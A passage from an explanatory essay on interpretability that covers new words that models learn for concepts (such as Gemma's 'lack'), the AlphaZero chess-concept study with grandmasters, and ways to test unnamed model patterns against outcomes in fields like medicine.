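The long explanations worked well for most properties, but Gemma didn't write them alone, because a stronger model condensed Gemma's replies to twelve questions into one instruction. A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. The explanation for wrong answers was to give random words or strings of characters, which would produce wrong answers, but so would many other instructions.

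Gemma gave some odd synonyms, such as "lack" for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that means something to models that it doesn't mean to people. But they tested only models, and a person given the same request might also answer briefly. Other odd synonyms may come from the starting word. The word that made the model say "like" more often began as "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as synonyms for it, which had almost no effect.

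Nearly all these properties were human concepts that the researchers taught to a machine. The property closest to a machine's own concept was that Gemini assigns an answer a higher probability than it assigns a reference answer. The new word for this property worked 67% of the time, while putting five examples in the request instead worked 28% of the time. Gemma had therefore learned something about the probabilities Gemini assigns that the five examples didn't convey, but no person learned the concept.

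People would also have to learn a new word from examples, as the grandmasters did with the puzzles, because they can't learn it by having the numbers that represent it adjusted, as a model can. The puzzles and the new words are therefore better seen as parts of one method. A name would help players discuss AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre and notice when they disagree about it, but only after they had studied enough examples to know what the name refers to.

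### Beyond the board

Chess suited the grandmaster study better than most other subjects would have. AlphaZero and the players had access to the same complete position. The researchers could compare the plans AlphaZero's search preferred with those it rejected, and they could measure novelty against a long record of human games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to check whether a new concept is useful at the frontiers of science or medicine, and they haven't tried their method on other systems. Extracting concepts may turn out to be easier than checking their usefulness. According to *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, Collin Burns has argued that methods that find concepts without human labels should still work on superhuman systems.

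Most importantly, chess has a score that doesn't depend on the teacher. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's, which was reasonable only because AlphaZero wins games. If a medical model taught doctors to read scans and they then agreed with it more often, they might have learned its mistakes.

Some subjects have a substitute for the board and the score. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof line by line, though a correct proof may not help anyone understand the idea behind it. In medicine, tissue slides could serve as the board and the patients' later health as the score, but that score takes years to arrive, and treatment alters it. For a concept like *good*, people don't agree on what should serve as the board or the score.

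When people can't be taught a concept, they can still test its predictions. Suppose a model contains an unnamed pattern that is strong for some tumours and weak for others. Researchers could record its strength for 400 patients whom doctors consider equally at risk, then track who relapses. If 30% of the 200 patients with the strong pattern relapsed, compared with 10% of the others, the difference would be about five times its standard error. The pattern would contain information that the doctors lacked, even if nobody could say what it was. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with other hospitals' equipment, in case the pattern came from one scanner rather than from the tumours.

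A similar test can show whether the pattern affects the model's decisions. Gurnee and colleagues had names for the patterns they swapped in Claude, but a researcher could swap two unnamed ones and record which answers change. With enough trials, people could predict some of what the machine will do without sharing its concept. But they would be relying on past results, which are least informative about cases unlike those already tested. A doctor who knew only the pattern's success rate would have to wait for errors to learn that a thicker slice of tissue misleads the model, while one who knew that the pattern measured, say, how crowded the cells are could guess this beforehand.
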